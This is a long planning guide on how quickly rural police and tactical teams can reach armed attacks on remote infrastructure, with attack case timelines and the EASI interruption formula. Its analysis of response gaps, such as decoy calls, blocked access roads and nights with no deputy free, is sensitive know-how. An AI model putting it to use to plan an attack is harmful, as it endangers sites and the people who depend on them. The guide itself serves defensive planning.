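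Sutter County's real roster for the city of Live Oak, which pays the sheriff to police it, provided no better coverage. The budget covered 13.2 positions, including dispatchers and supervisors, but only six were for ordinary patrol deputies. Those six were split into two groups of three that worked alternating days, and one position was vacant. On about half of all days, that left two deputies to cover the day and night shifts, so only one was on duty at a time unless somebody worked overtime.

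### What else they have to do

The Sutter County Sheriff's Office sorts calls into four priorities. The first is for threats to life, and the second is for urgent calls involving property, threats or a situation that could escalate. An alarm at an unstaffed site would probably count as a property call until someone confirmed that armed people were inside. The owner can raise the alarm's priority by having cameras and a guard who can describe what they show. Even then, deputies could have other emergencies to handle. Live Oak alone produced 1,582 first-priority calls in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, more than four a day.

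In October 2025 Live Oak's council voted to end its contract with the sheriff because the city could not afford it. According to the Gridley Herald's *the expense of safety* (2025), the sheriff thought the city needed fourteen deputies instead of the seven it was paying for, but could not have supplied fourteen. The sheriff's office warned that without a new contract it would answer only essential calls, such as felony assaults, missing persons and domestic violence. Deputies would come from other parts of the county and take longer to arrive, and the highway patrol would handle traffic accidents.

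A year later, the office posted a list of the calls its deputies would and would not answer in Live Oak under a cheaper contract. Ahumada (2026), in *Sheriff's Office Won't Respond to Certain Calls in California City*, reported that the proposal would provide four deputies and one sergeant from December 1 and cut the deputies on duty from two to one. Instead of a deputy, some callers would reach an automated system, which CBS News' *Live Oak makes major cuts to law enforcement services* described as an AI system that takes reports by phone. Other sheriffs may go further. In December, Roebuck (2026), in *Should police agencies stop responding to DUI calls when staffing is cut?*, described a California sheriff's proposal to stop answering reports of drunk drivers.

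A remote site can benefit from a list like Sutter County's if it frees deputies for violent emergencies. The loss of a deputy matters more, because when Live Oak's only deputy needs a partner for a dangerous call, the partner has to come from the rest of the county, where the remote sites are. The City of Live Oak told residents in a question-and-answer sheet that three deputies at times patrol that area, which covers 600 square miles. The city was defending its decision to leave the county's services, but the number is believable. A planner should ask for any such list, find out where a burglar alarm, a trespasser and a drone sighting fall on it, and check again whenever a nearby town renegotiates its contract.

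Immigration enforcement has more recently begun to take up deputies' time. Since September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security has offered to repay the salaries, benefits and some overtime of local officers who take on immigration powers, with bonuses for locating people who are in the country illegally. These officers use the powers during ordinary police work, such as traffic stops. In Governing's *Cash-Strapped Counties Face New Pressure to Enforce Immigration Law* (2025), Justin Smith, the incoming head of the National Sheriffs' Association, said understaffed rural departments could struggle to spare people even for the 40-hour training.

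For the invented county, training all ten patrol deputies would take 400 hours, only 2.4 percent of its annual patrol time. Arrests would probably take more time, because a deputy who is holding or driving a detainee cannot easily leave to answer an alarm. But the money could help if it pays for deputies the county would otherwise lose. The planner has to ask whether deputies in the program still answer ordinary calls, and who covers for them when they are away.

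### Tactical teams

A lone deputy can report what is happening and perhaps keep the attackers inside. Most plans rely on a tactical team to defeat several prepared gunmen in a building. Large cities and big sheriffs' offices often have full-time teams. Elsewhere, team members are patrol deputies, detectives and jail officers who leave their usual work when called. Rural agencies commonly share a regional team, each contributing a few people.

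Brooks found that 57 percent of sheriffs' offices with at least 100 sworn officers had a full-time unit for special operations such as SWAT. Among smaller offices, 14 percent had a full-time unit, 28 percent assigned the work to people with other duties, and about 57 percent had nobody assigned to it. These figures may overstate what the smaller offices can do, since an office could count one deputy who trains with a neighbor's team. Only 6 percent of the smaller offices had anyone assigned to bomb disposal.

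The National Tactical Officers Association, the professional body for these teams, publishes a voluntary standard that grades them by the missions they can take on. Its 2018 edition recommended 26 members for a team that carries out planned hostage rescues, and 19 for one that does most other tactical work, such as dealing with barricaded gunmen. It also recommended that part-time members train for 16 hours a month and another 40 hours a year, and that full-time teams spend about a quarter of their working hours on training.

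The median number of sworn officers in sheriffs' offices with fewer than 100 is also 19, so a typical rural sheriff would have to send everyone, including the jailers, to field even the smaller team. Sharing a regional team would solve this problem in principle, and the training time would be manageable. If the hypothetical county contributed three deputies, their training would use about 4 percent of its patrol hours.

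A regional team with 20 names on its list will not have 20 people available at 3 a.m. Most will be asleep in several counties, some will be on vacation, and a few may be unable to leave because they are the only deputy on duty in their own county. The planner should ask how many members turned out for each of the last five calls and how many hours the team trained together last year. A team of eight that trains one day a month may be excellent at arresting one armed man in a farmhouse, the kind of job it mostly does, and still be too small to search a power station.

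Each FBI field office has a tactical team of agents who spend most of their time on investigations. The FBI's full-time Hostage Rescue Team is at Quantico, Virginia, and aims to be ready to leave within four hours of a call; travel time adds to that. The equipment each kind of responder brings varies a good deal with budgets, so a planner should ask to see it.

| | Patrol officers | Part-time tactical team | FBI teams |
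|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Handgun; often a rifle or shotgun in the car | Rifles, marksmen, tear gas, distraction grenades | The same, with more marksmen and more specialized weapons |
| Armor | Soft vest that stops handgun bullets; sometimes rifle-proof plates in the car | Rifle-proof plates, helmets and shields; often a shared armored vehicle | Full armor and armored vehicles, which may have to follow by road or air |
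| Breaching | A pry bar or ram, if anything | Rams, saws and hydraulic tools; explosives on some teams | Mechanical, cutting and explosive tools |
| Night vision | Flashlight; sometimes a thermal camera or drone | Some members, on better-funded teams | Usual |
| Medical support | Tourniquet and first-aid kit | Often a medic who trains with the team | Medics with the team |
| Endurance | One shift, with other calls waiting | Several hours; seldom a second team to relieve the first | A field office's team can call on others; the Hostage Rescue Team can work for days |

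Armor may matter most for the first officers on the scene, because an ordinary police vest will not stop a rifle bullet. Endurance matters later, because a part-time team could become exhausted, with nobody to replace it, during the six hours or more that NRC staff allowed for police to become useful at a reactor.

### Hazards inside an industrial site

Even well-equipped officers may hesitate to enter a substation, with good reason. High-voltage current can jump through the air to someone who hasn't touched anything, and a fallen cable can electrify the ground around it. Officers can't tell by looking whether a transformer is live, and cutting power to the whole site may cause the outage the attackers wanted. They need an engineer who can be reached at any hour and can shut off one section at a time.

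Some control rooms and server rooms have systems that put out fires by flooding the room with gas. Carbon dioxide can kill anyone inside at the concentration needed to put out a fire. Other gases are safer for a few minutes, but the discharge is loud and can make it hard to see. Smoke from a police distraction grenade may trip the detectors and set off the system. Gas masks would not save the officers, because the masks filter air but do not supply oxygen. Someone at the site has to know how to disable the discharge and have the authority to accept the fire risk.

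Large windowless buildings deprive a tactical team of several advantages. Marksmen outside can't see targets, and officers have to search long rows of identical equipment, leaving people behind to watch the junctions. The steel doors that delayed the attackers also delay the police. Working keys, access cards, floor plans and a live view from the site's cameras help, unless the attackers have captured the guard who keeps them.

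Steel and concrete block radio signals, and officers from different counties may not share a channel even outdoors. If the radios fail in an attack, nobody outside can direct the search or warn officers that another team is coming toward them. An officer from each agency should walk through the building with an ordinary handset and mark where it stops working. The owner can then install equipment that relays police signals indoors, with its own backup power.

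Attackers can use a cheap drone to watch the police arrive or to carry explosives over a fence. Until December 2025, only a few federal departments had clear legal authority to jam, seize or destroy a drone in flight. Congress then extended that authority to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense law. Officers must first complete federal training and certification, and may use only equipment on a federal list. They may act against credible threats to certain places and events, including critical infrastructure.

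The law permits a rural sheriff to stop a drone in 2026, but few offices with twenty deputies are likely to have the trained people and equipment to do it. The act did not give site owners this power. Federal law treats drones as aircraft and bans private jamming, so a guard who shoots down or jams a drone may be committing a crime. Any officer can still look for the person flying the drone, which takes no special equipment.

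### What to ask each agency

| Agency | What to ask | Answers that should worry a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch center | Which agency gets a call from each gate? What priority does a confirmed armed attack get, and an unconfirmed alarm? | The software can't find the address. Alarms wait until a deputy is free. |
| Sheriff or town police | Who worked at 3 a.m. on these ten nights, and what were they doing? How many patrol positions are vacant? | "We have twenty deputies." One deputy covers the county, or officers are on call at home. |
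| The same agency | Which calls will you stop answering if you lose more staff? Which contracts or federal programs use your deputies? | A town contract is about to end. Nobody has decided who covers for deputies on other work. |
| State police | How many troopers are on duty in this area overnight? May they act on private land without the sheriff's request? | The nearest trooper covers several counties. Troopers go home at midnight. |
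| Neighboring agencies | Would you send officers if it left your own county empty? Who can approve that at night? | Only the sheriff can approve it, and nobody has the sheriff's home number. |
| Tactical team | How many members came to each of your last five calls? How many hours did you train together? Who relieves you? | Eight of twenty came. The team has never trained in a large building, or has nobody to relieve it. |
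| FBI field office | What would make you send a team? Has anyone from your office visited the site? | The office has no contact at the site and would wait for the sheriff to ask. |
| Police, for drones | Who holds the federal certification, and where is the equipment? Does this site qualify for protection? | The only certified officers work at the state capital's airport or stadium. |
| Fire and ambulance services | Will you enter while attackers may still be inside? Do you know about the gas and high-voltage equipment? | Crews wait until police declare the whole site safe, and nobody has agreed who treats the wounded before then. |

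## Measuring how long responders take to arrive

If one deputy, then a few state troopers and finally a tactical team would respond to a remote site, a planner needs to know when each would arrive. Most published police response times start at the 911 call or later and end when the first officer reaches the address. They leave out the time between the start of an attack and the call, and any further wait for enough officers to stop it.

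### From the alarm to effective arrival

A response has seven stages, and no single organization records all of them.

| Stage | What happens | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the alarm | A guard or a monitoring center decides whether the alarm is genuine | The owner or monitoring company, in alarm logs and camera recordings |
| Calling | That person reaches a 911 call taker and explains the problem | The owner's phone records and the 911 center |
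| Dispatch | A dispatcher finds a free officer and assigns the call | The dispatch center |
| Travel | The officer drives to the site | The dispatch center, sometimes with GPS data from the car |
| Gaining entry | The officer gets through the gate | The owner's gate log and cameras, if they are working |
| Assembling | More officers arrive, put on their equipment and agree on a plan | The dispatch center for arrivals; the tactical team's own report for the rest |
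| Moving to the attackers | Officers cross the site and search it | Radio and body camera recordings; often nobody |

The middle stages have the best records because dispatchers log them as they work. Dispatch software typically stores the times when an officer sets out, arrives and finishes (Payne and Kisarauskas 2020, *Alaska State Troopers C Detachment Patrol Staffing Study Final Report*). Published response times therefore tend to cover the period from dispatch to first arrival. The police don't know how long the owner took to check the alarm, and they seldom log when enough officers had gathered to act.

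Agencies also start timing at different points. Johnson County, Kansas' *Median Sheriff response time (minutes) to high priority emergency calls (unincorporated area)* starts when the emergency call comes in. The Anchorage Police Department reports the time it takes to answer 911 calls as a separate measure. An agency that starts timing at dispatch leaves out the time a call spent waiting for a free officer, which may be the longest stage in a county with one deputy on duty. *Crisis response times*, in the police trade publication Law Officer, says some agencies make an officer wait until a second unit is available, so no one reaches the scene until two units are free.

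At the hypothetical pumping station, the sheriff would report a response time of twelve minutes, from the guard's call to the deputy's arrival. The owner would count from 2:00, when the sensors tripped, and get sixteen minutes. If the sheriff needs until 2:45 to gather enough officers, effective arrival takes 45 minutes. The owner can shorten the four minutes between the alarm and the call, and any wait at the gate, without asking the police for anything.

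### Published response times

The United States has no good national figure for how quickly police reach rural emergencies. Agencies choose their own definitions of response time, and the small agencies that cover remote sites often publish no figures.

Police respond faster in cities. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the median response time to Priority 1 calls was 4 minutes 7 seconds in the second quarter of 2026, against a five-minute target, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Average Response Time to Police Priority 1 Calls*. The figure is a median despite the title, and Priority 1 calls are less than 1 percent of the city's total. In Albemarle County, Virginia, which has both suburbs and open country, police aim to reach urban calls in under five minutes. They are beating that goal but struggling with rural calls, according to Cville Right Now's *Rural calls present challenges for Albemarle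 County police*.

The smallest police departments provided little useful data when Fox 13, a Utah television station, collected response times from departments in the state. Aurora, whose department has two part-time employees, gave an average of 9 minutes 50 seconds for all calls, urgent or not. Blanding's chief answered "anecdotally, within 2 minutes" and had only 22 calls on which to base an estimate. A planner could not use either figure to estimate response time to a site twenty miles outside town.

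Alaska's state troopers cover far larger areas. In one region north of Anchorage, they routinely answered calls across about 20,000 square miles. *Alaska State Troopers B Detachment Patrol Staffing Study* (Payne, 2018) used seven years of the region's dispatch records to calculate how many troopers it needed, but the evidence on response times is mainly officials' and residents' impressions. About six troopers at a time patrol the Matanuska-Susitna Borough, the most populous part of the region, and some calls outside its core take hours, according to Mat-Su Sentinel's *A newly proposed state trooper post would bolster patrols*. Residents quoted in KTNA's *Lack of Trooper Presence Concerns Residents in Upper Valley* said they had waited hours or that nobody had come.

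Payne and Kisarauskas studied a detachment in western Alaska that had 41 troopers and nine sergeants for 216,077 square miles, an area larger than California. The detachment had no central dispatch system, so there were no travel or arrival times to analyze. Troopers could take days to deal with a report because of weather and more urgent work.

Slow police response also leaves fewer calls on record. In Cooper Landing, south of Anchorage, some residents stopped making emergency calls because troopers took so long to arrive, according to Radio Kenai's *Statewide Trooper Shortage Leads To Long Response Times*. If a planner finds only three urgent calls near a site in five years, that low number isn't evidence that police service there is good.

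The most quoted response time for armed attacks comes from the Advanced Law Enforcement Rapid Response Training center (ALERRT) at Texas State University, which works with the FBI to track attacks on crowds. *Civilian Response to Active Shooter Events* (Blair, Nichols and colleagues) reports that responders take an average of three minutes to arrive, plus several more to find and stop the attacker. That average covers only the attacks with a known response time, and a news analysis on Portside calls the information incomplete. The attacks happened mostly at businesses, schools and public places, where, unlike at a substation at night, many people can call 911 and a patrol car is usually nearby.

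In ALERRT's data on 597 attacks from 2000 to 2024, 58 percent ended before police arrived, and in more than half of those the attacker had fled (City of Madison, *2000-2024 Active Attack Data*, 2025). *United States Active Shooter Events from 2000 to 2010* (Blair and Martaindale, 2013) found that 49 percent of 84 attacks ended before police arrived. So even in towns, police arrive too late to intervene in about half of these attacks. Blair and Martaindale also report that once police arrive, they often have to search the whole site before declaring it secure, because callers give conflicting descriptions, and that in a large building the search can take hours.

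According to an article from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the average attack lasts five minutes, and rural agencies may respond more slowly because their officers are spread more thinly. The article does not give a figure for the difference.

Almost no one has measured how long tactical teams take to arrive, though there are a few local estimates. A lieutenant in rural Scott County, Missouri, said at least five of the team's nine members could be ready and on the scene in 30 minutes (Southeast Missourian, *Area police prepare for active shooters*). Five is far short of the nineteen that the tactical officers' association recommends for most such work. Before the sheriff of Lyon County, Nevada, formed a team in the 1980s, tactical help generally took several hours to arrive, according to *Sheriff Pope's Message of the Week* (Pope, 2024).

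In *A Multi-Method Study of Special Weapons and Tactics Teams*, Klinger and Rojek (2008) found 1,183 agencies with some kind of tactical team and asked them for a standard report after each incident. Fewer than one in ten sent any, and seven agencies supplied more than half of the 476 reports. In a separate survey, 88 percent of the teams that responded were part-time. A planner should treat a team's claim that it can arrive in thirty minutes as unverified until the team can show records that support it.

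### Metcalf, 2013

The shooting at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, just outside San Jose, California, has the best public timeline of any attack on the US power grid. Most of the timeline comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Assault on California Power Station Raises Alarm on Potential for Terrorism* (2014), which drew on company filings, surveillance video and interviews. The last entry comes from Kovaleski, Wagner and Villarreal (2014), who interviewed deputies for NBC Bay Area.

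| Time, April 16, 2013 | Event | Minutes from first shots |
|---|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | Someone cuts telephone cables near the substation | −33 |
| 1:31 | Shooting begins from outside the fence | 0 |
| 1:37 | Motion sensors at the substation send an alarm | 6 |
| 1:41 | The sheriff's department receives a 911 call | 10 |
| 1:45 | The company's control center, 90 miles away, gets an equipment-failure alarm | 14 |
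| 1:50 | Shooting ends | 19 |
| 1:51 | Officers arrive, cannot get past the locked fence, see nothing suspicious and leave | 20 |
| 3:15 | A company worker arrives to survey the damage | 104 |
| About 3:30 | Deputies at the site ask for more help | About 119 |

A dispatch report would show a ten-minute response, which is good for a site on the edge of a city and would be excellent in open country. But the first officers arrived a minute too late, and theirs was not an effective arrival because they didn't enter the site or realize that there had been an attack. They needed someone who had a key and could see the transformers, and that person arrived 84 minutes after they did.

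Half of the twenty minutes passed before anyone called the police. The Journal reported that an engineer at a neighboring power plant whose phone still worked made the call, but Tellus Venture, a consultancy that covered a state briefing on the attack, reported that the company's own staff did. Tellus Venture also reported that the phone companies had noticed the lost connections half an hour before the shooting but told nobody because they didn't know what the problem was or where.

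If the company had called the moment the fence alarm sounded and the patrol car had still taken ten minutes, it would have arrived at 1:47, three minutes before the shooting ended. The officers might have scared the attackers off, or they might have driven into rifle fire in the dark. An earlier call would have improved first arrival but not brought effective arrival much closer.

Accounts of what happened later that night conflict. Two deputies, whom Kovaleski and colleagues did not name, said that more support took over five hours to arrive and that commanders had played down the attack. The undersheriff had already written to a member of Congress that the office "immediately arranged" for more resources. If the deputies are right, a full response began about seven hours after the first shot, when it could only help the investigation.

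Official sources also give different times for the 911 call. Fugere (2014), in *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, a presentation by an engineer at the state utility regulator, puts the call at 1:41, as the Journal does. An earlier version of the slides, the California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), puts it at 1:30, a minute before the first shots on the video. The police response therefore took ten minutes according to the later version and 21 according to the earlier one. Owners can avoid such discrepancies by checking their alarm, camera and gate clocks against the dispatch center's clock every few months.

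### Moore County, 2022

On December 3, 2022, someone shot at two Duke Energy substations ten miles apart in Moore County, North Carolina. Power failed in Carthage just after 7 p.m. and across the south of the county less than an hour later. Sandhills Sentinel's *Sheriff says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active* quotes the sheriff as saying that evidence of vandalism was found as utility companies began responding to the substations. ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved* also reports that deputies and utility crews found the damage when they went to the source of the failure.

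Public accounts don't seem to include the time the first officer reached either substation, so nobody outside the investigation can calculate a response time. The figure would not mean much anyway, because the outage sent people to the substations, and by then the attackers had done their damage. A deputy parked nearby might have heard the shots, but one waiting for a call could not have prevented the damage.

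The interval between the two outages is more instructive. WRAL (2023) reported that Carthage was hit first and that the more critical damage came afterward at West End. If police had known within ten minutes that the Carthage outage was deliberate, they might have had time to send cars to the county's other substations. That depends on the first two stages of the response, in which the utility checks its equipment, recognizes an attack and reports it. Cameras would help more with those stages than another patrol car would. Even with a quick warning, though, a county with two deputies on duty can't watch many substations, and a blackout brings other emergency calls.

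After the Moore County substation shooting, thousands of people lost power for days, and a woman who depended on oxygen equipment died. Three years later, police had no new leads (George, 2025, *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later*).

### Coastal GasLink, 2022

Shortly after midnight on February 17, 2022, security staff at a Coastal GasLink pipeline construction site in northern British Columbia told police that about twenty people, some with axes, were attacking guards and vehicles. The site was at kilometer 63 of a forest road, the only road in. Officers found the road blocked at kilometer 41 by trees, fires and other obstacles, and at kilometer 43 by an old school bus, which they cleared with the company's help. By the time officers reached the site, the attackers had wrecked machinery and buildings worth millions of dollars.

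Police have given two accounts of the rest. On the day of the attack, the RCMP (2022) said that people at the first roadblock threw smoke bombs and burning sticks at officers, injuring one, and that officers found nobody at the site. Five days later, the regional commander said that three on-call officers had come from the town of Houston, about 65 kilometers from the site, and that the extra officers they called for "didn't come for hours". More than a year after the attack, a different commander said in an interview that the officers had started from a police post partway down the road, met nobody at the roadblocks, and seen the attackers near the site and chased them until an officer was hurt. *The RCMP Finally Released Details about the CGL Pipeline Attack* (Follett Hosgood, 2023) compares the two accounts. The RCMP stood by the later one and did not explain the change.

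The force has not published an arrival time, and it declined to tell Follett Hosgood whether it was still dark when officers reached the site. In both accounts, though, a few officers were clearing a road alone at night while a much larger group destroyed what the officers had come to protect. If the regional commander was right about the reinforcements, enough officers to be effective arrived hours after the first few, or never did.

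Having only one road out did not make the site easy to seal, because every available officer was heading for the attack, leaving nobody to watch the road or the highway junction. Police now think the attackers left on snowmobiles along the pipeline route, rejoined the road twenty kilometers away and drove out. In December 2022 the RCMP (2022) still could not identify them.

A timed drive on a clear road would not have revealed any of this. For any site with one access road, the planner needs a second estimate that assumes somebody has blocked the road. To make that estimate, the planner has to find out who owns a machine that can clear the road, whether its operator will answer the phone at 1 a.m., and whether the machine is on the responders' side of the obstacle. The planner also has to find out how many police, if any, could arrive by air or on foot.

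### False alarms, weather and other calls

Sixteen months after the shooting, burglars cut through the fence at Metcalf and stole construction tools. PG&E had repaired the fence alarms after the shooting. According to its *2014 Internal Electric Incident Review* (2014), a control center operator received fence alarms at 2:02, 2:18 and 2:41 a.m., checked the cameras each time, saw nothing and cleared the alarms. Guards at the site had not made their patrols, and a foreman noticed the hole at 6:00 a.m. The first stage of the response therefore lasted almost four hours, regardless of how far away the nearest deputy was.

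PG&E blamed poor training and supervision, and noted that the operators had a very high workload. Operators who see hundreds of harmless alarms for every real one will start to clear them quickly. Dispatchers can also start to discount calls from a site that keeps reporting stray deer and loose panels, and they will then take longer to send help. An owner should count each sensor's false alarms every month and fix the worst sensors before asking the sheriff for a faster response.

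Bad weather slows the drive and can ground a helicopter. It also causes crashes and power cuts, which occupy the deputies who would respond to the facility. A timed drive in snow measures only the slower drive, so the planner should also check how many officers were free during recent storms.

Other calls are the main reason an average can mislead. Payne gives an example of four troopers on duty between midnight and 3:00 a.m. One takes a noise complaint, another takes a burglary, a third stops a drunk driver, and the fourth helps with the arrest. On average, fewer than two of them are busy over the three hours. But all four are busy from 1:15 to 1:30, so if an alarm came in then, no one could respond until a trooper finished or left another call. Payne's records also leave out the drive back from remote calls. A trooper who has just finished a call at the far end of the region is listed as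 available but may be an hour away.

Measured response times also go out of date. In *Staffing Levels are the Most Important Factor Influencing Police Response Times*, Mourtgos studied a police agency whose median response time rose sharply in 2020, especially for less urgent calls. If staffing matters that much, a site's figures will no longer be reliable once the sheriff loses a few deputies.

### Measuring one site

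Most of the work is asking for records and driving roads. A planner can do it in a few weeks, apart from the seasonal drives.

1. *Fix the start and the finish.* The clock starts when a sensor trips. It should stop twice, once at first arrival and again when the number of officers the plan requires are inside the gate with their equipment.
2. *Time the owner's own stages.* Trip a sensor without telling the night guard or the monitoring center, and see how long they take to assess it and pick up the phone. Warn the dispatch center beforehand, and have someone stop the guard before the call goes through.
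3. *Ask for dispatch records.* Request three to five years of high-priority calls from the area around the site, such as armed robberies, burglaries in progress and assaults. Ask for every time stamp, not a summary, and for the calls that officers never reached. Serious incidents should also show when the second, fourth and eighth officers arrived.
4. *Drive the routes.* Start from where deputies actually are at 3 a.m., according to their logs, because the station may be empty. Repeat the drive at different hours and in the worst season, and include the time it takes to open the gate and walk to the most distant building. A deputy using lights and siren will be quicker than a planner at the speed limit, so ask the agency how much to allow for that.
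5. *Test the whole chain.* The sheriff and the dispatch supervisor can agree to an unannounced test within a certain month. The dispatcher sends the call, tells the deputy at once that it is a test, and the deputy drives at normal speed. Nobody should race to an imaginary attack, and any real emergency cancels the test. A fake 911 call without the agency's agreement is dangerous and probably a crime.
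6. *Ask the tactical team for its last five callouts.* For each, get the time of the request, the time the first member arrived and the time the team was ready to move. If nobody wrote these down, time the next callout or training day.

Response times will be skewed, because a response can take an hour longer than usual but never an hour less. Suppose a site's records show twenty urgent calls, and the first responder arrived after 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 26, 29, 33, 41, 58 and 147 minutes. The average is 28 minutes, which is longer than fifteen of the twenty responses. Without the 147-minute response, the average drops to 22.

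The median, 19 minutes, describes an ordinary night much better. The 90th percentile is 41 minutes, meaning that an officer arrived within that time on nine calls in ten. A plan that relies on the police should use the 90th percentile, because attackers can choose a bad night. It should also include the 147-minute response and explain what caused the delay. If the only deputy was at a hospital with a prisoner, a delay like that will happen again.

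With only twenty calls, the 90th percentile depends on the slowest two or three. With fewer than that, it is more honest to list them all. The planner should also add up the stage times for each call before calculating percentiles, because one snowstorm can delay the dispatch, the drive and entry at the gate on the same night. Calls where nobody arrived have no arrival time and tend to be left out of the spreadsheet, but they should be included and ranked as the slowest.

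## Calculating whether they arrive in time

After measuring how long responders take to arrive, a planner compares that time with how long the attackers need. Both times vary from one attack to another, so the result is a probability that the responders will arrive in time.

### The critical detection point

At the hypothetical pumping station, the attack lasts from 2:00 to 2:20, and the deputy needs sixteen minutes' warning. The attackers are crossing the yard at 2:04 when they pass the critical detection point, the last place on their route where detecting them still leaves responders enough time. They reach the fence sensors before that point. Sensors on the steel door, which they reach at 2:05, would detect them a minute too late.

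To find the latest point at which detection leaves responders enough time, a planner starts at the target and works backward, adding the time attackers need to cross each barrier and stretch of ground until the total equals the response time. If the total for the whole site is less than the response time, no sensor on the site can give enough warning. At the pumping station, attackers need 20 minutes after reaching the fence. If the station needs the larger group of officers, who take 45 minutes to gather, somebody would have to notice the attackers 25 minutes before they reached the fence.

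*Small Modular Reactor and Microreactor Security-by-Design Lessons Learned* (Evans, 2024) calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the chance that a sensor trips by the chance that an operator correctly identifies the cause. If a fence sensor trips for 95 percent of intruders but a tired operator recognizes only 60 percent of those intruders on camera, the probability of detection is 0.57.

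### The EASI formula

In the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories turned this comparison into a formula called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it as something an analyst could work out on a programmable pocket calculator, and Sandia was still teaching a spreadsheet version decades later. For a site with one sensor, it is:

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × Φ((D − R) / √(σD² + σR²))

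- P(communication) is the chance that the alarm gets through to the responders.
- D is the average time the attackers still need when the sensor trips.
- R is the average time from that moment until the responders arrive, including the time to check the alarm and make the call.
- σD and σR are the standard deviations of those two times, which measure how much they vary.
- Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In a spreadsheet it is NORM.S.DIST, with TRUE as the second argument.

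The Φ term, or timing term, is the chance that responders arrive in time once they have the alarm. It is exactly one half when D and R are equal. To reach 0.9, D has to exceed R by 1.28 times the square-root term, which is the combined spread. The US military design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* advises that a building's total delay should generally equal the guards' response time. By this formula, guards at a building that follows this advice would arrive too late half the time.

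With several sensors, the responders get a chance at each one, provided that all the earlier ones have failed:

P(interruption) = A₁T₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂T₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃T₃ + …

Each A is the probability of an alarm at that sensor, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of communication. Each T is the timing term, calculated from the delay remaining at that sensor.

Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, works through an imaginary nuclear site whose guards need four minutes to respond. A camera in the yard detects only 30 percent of intruders, when they are still 7.6 minutes from their target. A sensor on the outer door detects 97 percent with 3.6 minutes left, and one on the inner door detects the same share with six seconds left. Communication succeeds 90 percent of the time. The probability of interruption is only 0.352 because the critical detection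 point lies between the camera and the outer door, so the only sensor before it is the unreliable camera.

If the guards respond in three minutes instead of four, the outer door's sensor becomes useful and the probability rises to nearly 0.9. If they still take four minutes but the camera is improved to detect 80 percent of intruders, the probability is 0.751. Better sensors on the inner door would barely change it.

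### A rural data center

Suppose a data center in open country has an unarmed guard at night. Attackers need an average of 12 minutes to finish the attack after they trip the fence sensor, and the first deputy arrives after an average of 25 minutes. Each standard deviation is 30 percent of its mean, or 3.6 minutes for the attackers and 7.5 minutes for the deputy. The probability of detection is 0.9, and the probability of communication is 0.95.

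The deputy is 13 minutes too slow on average, and the combined standard deviation is √(3.6² + 7.5²), or 8.3 minutes. Dividing −13 by 8.3 gives −1.56, and Φ(−1.56) is about 0.06. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.95 gives about 0.05, so the deputy would arrive in time for about one attack in twenty.

An ordinary building may delay intruders for less than twelve minutes. The US military standard *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006) gives an example in which intruders take a nominal 8 minutes 39 seconds to climb a fence, break through an outer door and a hardened inner door, and work for three minutes.

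| Delay after detection | Average arrival | Timing term | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 45 minutes | 25 minutes, but 60 on one night in ten | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 45 minutes | 90 minutes (tactical team) | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 160 minutes | 90 minutes (tactical team) | 0.90 | 0.77 |

A timing term of 0.9 requires about 45 minutes of delay if one deputy is enough, and about 160 minutes if only a tactical team can act. Both delays are about 1.8 times the average arrival time. That ratio holds whenever both standard deviations are 30 percent, and it is a useful first check on any site. But delay cannot compensate for missed alarms. With these sensors and phone lines, even a vault that held for a week would leave the probability of interruption at 0.86.

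### Why averages mislead

The third row of the table describes a county where no deputy is free one time in ten, and when that happens the average arrival time is 60 minutes. The overall average rises only from 25 minutes to 28.5, but the timing term falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Getting it back to 0.90 would take about eleven more minutes of delay.

The 0.84 figure is too high if the attackers can choose the night. It averages a 0.90 chance on ordinary nights with a 0.25 chance on bad ones. If attackers listen to police radio, or report a fake shooting at the other end of the county, the chance is 0.25. A planner should therefore calculate the chance for bad nights separately and decide whether it is acceptable.

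The formula also assumes that response times follow a bell curve, which real ones don't. The twenty calls used earlier had an average response time of 28 minutes and, because one response took 147 minutes, a standard deviation of about 30. A bell curve with those figures has about one responder in six arriving before the alarm. With 45 minutes of delay, it gives a timing term of 0.70. A planner can avoid this problem by calculating the chance of arriving in time for each of the twenty recorded response times, using only the spread in the delay, and then averaging the results, which gives 0.86. The bell curve's figure was too low here, but with other records it could as easily be too high.

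Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticize the traditional practice of estimating delay by adding up the time for each task, with little regard for uncertainty, complexity or the attackers' loss of efficiency over a long series of tasks. Sasser does allow for uncertainty, but assumes that the task times are independent, when in reality a team with the right saw will probably be quick at every barrier. This assumption can make a site look safer than it is. If a planner enters the 45 minutes as nine separate five-minute barriers, each with a 30 percent standard deviation, the variations partly cancel out and the timing term rises from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the site's defenses are unchanged.

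Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2014) has worked on including the uncertainty of the inputs in the result. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with pessimistic figures. If the data center's barriers last 35 minutes instead of 45, the timing term drops to 0.78.

### What Sandia found about small reactors

Sandia National Laboratories has applied these methods to hypothetical small reactors whose owners hope to manage without a large guard force. According to a set of Sandia slides, attacks on nuclear plants take minutes, while outside help may typically need 30 minutes or more. Sandia's analysts therefore asked what features a plant would need for a 30-minute response to succeed.

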